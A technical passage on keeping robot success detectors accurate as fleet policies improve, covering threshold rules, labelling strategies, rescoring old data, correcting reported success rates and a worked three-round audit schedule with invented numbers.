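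The threshold is a percentile of the scores from successful attempts. Yu and colleagues adjust the percentile after missed failures and false alarms. (A missed failure should lower the threshold and a false alarm should raise it. The rule as printed does the reverse, probably because of a sign error.)

A threshold set at a percentile of successes controls how often the monitor interrupts a good attempt, but it does not limit missed failures. Even if the threshold is correct for successes, the monitor can miss a new failure that stays close to the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of nearly 95% on four tasks, although a separate comparison gives 80% for hanging a mug. They do not report results for a threshold left unchanged, so the benefit of resetting it is unknown.

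Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, built a system called Sirius-Fleet with two monitors. One is a failure classifier, which they fine-tune each round on the latest human interventions, treating the moments before a person stepped in as failures. The other flags unfamiliar situations by their distance from clusters of earlier ones, using data from all rounds. Its threshold is the percentile

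$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2u}$$

where *u* is the share of the work that the robot does without human control. (The paper's text puts the share of human control in the exponent, but its plot and explanation fit only this version.) The threshold rises from the 78th percentile at *u* = 0 to the 92nd at 0.5 and the 94th at 0.9, so the monitor raises fewer alarms on tasks that the robot does well.

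Over three rounds, the policy's own success rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real robots, and robots and people together succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the rule may be weaker after the first round, because people no longer supervised everything and stepped in only after an alarm. If the monitor missed a new failure, people would intervene less, *u* would rise, and the threshold would become more lenient. Having people watch a random sample of attempts from start to finish would break this loop.

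### Labelling the detector's mistakes

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) describes regular retraining in an early robot fleet. Seven robots collected data to train a policy for 12 tasks, such as lifting a carrot or placing food on a plate. A success detector judged the final images of each attempt. For the detector's initial training data, a person spent about 30 minutes per task filming successes and failures, including near misses such as an object beside the plate.

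Once the robots were running, the detector made mistakes under new lighting, against new backgrounds and in new states the robots had discovered. The team labelled images from these conditions by hand and retrained the detector incrementally. For each new task, they repeated this until the detector seemed reliable. This took about 5,000 labelled images per task, while the fleet could produce about 23,000 attempts a day.

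The detector had false-positive rates of at most 2% and false-negative rates of at most 10% on images from a robot left out of its training data. But only 7% of the bottle-lifting images showed a success, so even with a false-positive rate of 1%, about one in eight accepted images would show a failure. Kalashnikov and colleagues did not test the detector on images from a later policy or compare the updated detector with a frozen one.

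Singh and colleagues needed far fewer labels for each task by letting the classifier choose them. They call this method active queries.

1. A person provides 80 images of the finished task, and a classifier learns from them.
2. The robot practises, with the logarithm of the classifier's success probability as its reward.
3. After a fixed number of time steps, the system picks the image with the highest success probability since the last query.
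4. The person answers whether it shows a success.
5. The answer joins the training data, the classifier updates, and practice resumes.

They queried every 250 steps for pushing a mug onto a coaster and for shelving a book, and every 500 steps for draping a cloth. They made 25, 75 and 50 queries respectively, in runs of about one and a half to four hours. They chose the intervals based on the expected length of training and the number of labels they could collect, and did not test other intervals for comparison.

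The highest-scoring images are useful to query because the policy is trained to reach them and any false positives must be among them. Querying the images with the least certain classifications worked less well. In ten trials per task, queries alone gave success rates of 60% for the mug, 100% for the cloth and 0% for the book. Combining them with VICE, which treats everything the policy produces as a failure example, gave 100% on all three. A classifier trained once on the initial examples gave 0% on every task.

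### Which rollouts to label

Most new labels should come from the latest policy, since the detector will have to judge that policy's failures next. Labeling high-scoring rollouts in that batch reveals failures that the detector accepts. Labeling near misses helps it learn the boundary between success and failure, and labeling rollouts that score near the threshold can also reveal successes that it rejects. *Physical AI* (2026) suggests that targeting policy-generated states and contact failures may work better than uniform sampling, but treats this as an open question.

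Engineers still need to label a random sample of rollouts to measure the detector's error rates. If they label only rollouts that the detector accepted, every failure they find is a false positive, so the measured false-positive rate is 100% whatever the true rate is. They should also keep the random sample out of the training data until they have used it to test the new detector.

However, labeling random examples is a poor way to teach a detector about a rare failure. In an exploratory test on short texts, Cieślak and Łubiński trained a classifier with only eight examples of the failure it was meant to catch, and its AUROC was 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised the AUROC to 0.550, while adding 80 examples of the failure raised it to 0.606.

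The refresh data also needs to include older failures. In the heart-recording experiment, refreshing the checker only on the improved models' output lowered its AUROC from 1.00 to 0.77 in one of the four settings, even with correct labels for the checker's own task. This happened because the new data contained too few of the failures it was supposed to recognise. Adding an equal number of examples from the original models kept the AUROC at 1.00 in every setting. A robot detector updated only on recent failures runs the same risk, and reusing stored recordings of older ones takes almost no extra work.

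### After the refresh

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes updating a faulty detector and rescoring existing data as the least invasive fix. Without rescoring, attempts with overhanging cups that the old detector accepted stay in the training set as successes. MT-Opt assigns rewards each time it loads stored attempts, so a better detector can correct old labels. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues leave stored rewards unchanged to give the value network a stable history. For a fleet that learns by imitating filtered attempts, rescoring seems clearly better, as long as audited labels always override the detector's.

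Past success rates also need a new estimate. *SAGE* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of search results, found that unrecorded changes in the judging standard looked like a decline in the system. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) deals with this in content moderation by recording versions and periodically relabelling old data. A fleet can do the same, and can also correct the reported rate *R* for the detector's errors:

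$$p = \frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

The error rates must come from the same round as *R*. In the first cup example, the frozen detector reported 78% success in round three. With that round's rates of *t* = 90% and *f* = 60%, the formula gives the true success rate of 60%. With the old *f* of 20%, it gives 83%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 78%.

Before switching, engineers should run the old and new detectors on the same audited rollouts. *RoboACE* (2026) compares whole robot systems this way, testing a candidate and the current version on the same tasks from the same starting positions and keeping one of them. A more cautious option is a shadow phase, in which the new detector would score a full round while the old one still supplied the labels. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes this approach for office software. It also argues that only what an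 update affects needs retesting. A new threshold, for example, changes the error rates but not the ranking of rollouts.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues accept an updated classifier only if its balanced accuracy on held-out frames exceeds 92%, and then move the deployed weights only a tenth of the way towards the new ones. If successive updates agreed, seven of them would move the deployed weights just over halfway to the new ones. This limits the harm from a bad update but also delays the benefit of a good one.

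Engineers also need to be able to undo a detector refresh. If a policy has already learned from the new detector's labels, restoring the old detector is not enough, so they should also keep the earlier policy and record which detector version labelled each rollout.

### A worked schedule for three rounds

The numbers in this example schedule are invented. The ten robots now make 100 attempts each per round, or 1,000 in total, because the original example had only 100 rollouts, few enough for a person to label them all. Each round, before the policy trains, a person audits enough random rollouts to find about 44 failures. If the detector accepted five or more of these failures as successes, it is refreshed.

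**Round 1.** The policy succeeds 60% of the time. In an audit of 110 rollouts, the detector accepts 9 of the 44 failures, and all 9 are among the 11 overhanging cups. Their scores overlap with those of the good cups, so a new threshold would not help. The person labels 200 more accepted rollouts, starting with the highest scores, and stages 50 overhanging cups. Engineers retrain the detector on these and the older data, keeping the 110 audited rollouts for testing. The new version accepts one of the 11 overhanging cups and still accepts 59 of the 66 good ones. Engineers rescore all 1,000 rollouts and train the policy.

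**Round 2.** The policy succeeds 80% of the time, so the audit needs 220 rollouts. The detector accepts 12 of the 44 failures. In 11 of these, the robot lowered the cup onto the coaster without letting go, which the first policy never did. These 11 rollouts score between 0.6 and 0.75, while nearly all successful rollouts score above 0.8. Engineers use half the audited rollouts to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, and check it on the other half. The true-positive rate drops from 90% to 87.5%, and the false-positive rate falls from 26% to 2.5%. They save the held-cup rollouts for the next retraining.

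In round 3, the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and the mix of failures has not changed. The audit takes 440 rollouts, and the detector accepts one of the 44 failures, so its labels can stay as they are. If the scores were calibrated in round 2 and the fleet uses them as probabilities, engineers add log 2.25, or 0.81, to the scores' log-odds to account for the new base rate. They also change the threshold to 0.9 so that the detector accepts the same rollouts as before.

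| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts audited | 110 | 220 | 440 |
| Failures accepted in the audit | 9 of 44 | 12 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Refresh | Retrain | Move the threshold | Recalibrate only |
| Success rate first reported | 62% | 77% | 79% |
| Success rate rescored with the final detector | 53% | 70.5% | 79% |
| True success rate | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Labelling the 770 audited rollouts would take 15 to 31 minutes in total at the speed Zhou and colleagues estimate. Rescoring shows a further gain of 8.5 points after round 2, when the rates first reported suggested that progress had nearly stopped. Correcting for the final detector's error rates in each round recovers the true rates of 60%, 80% and 90%.
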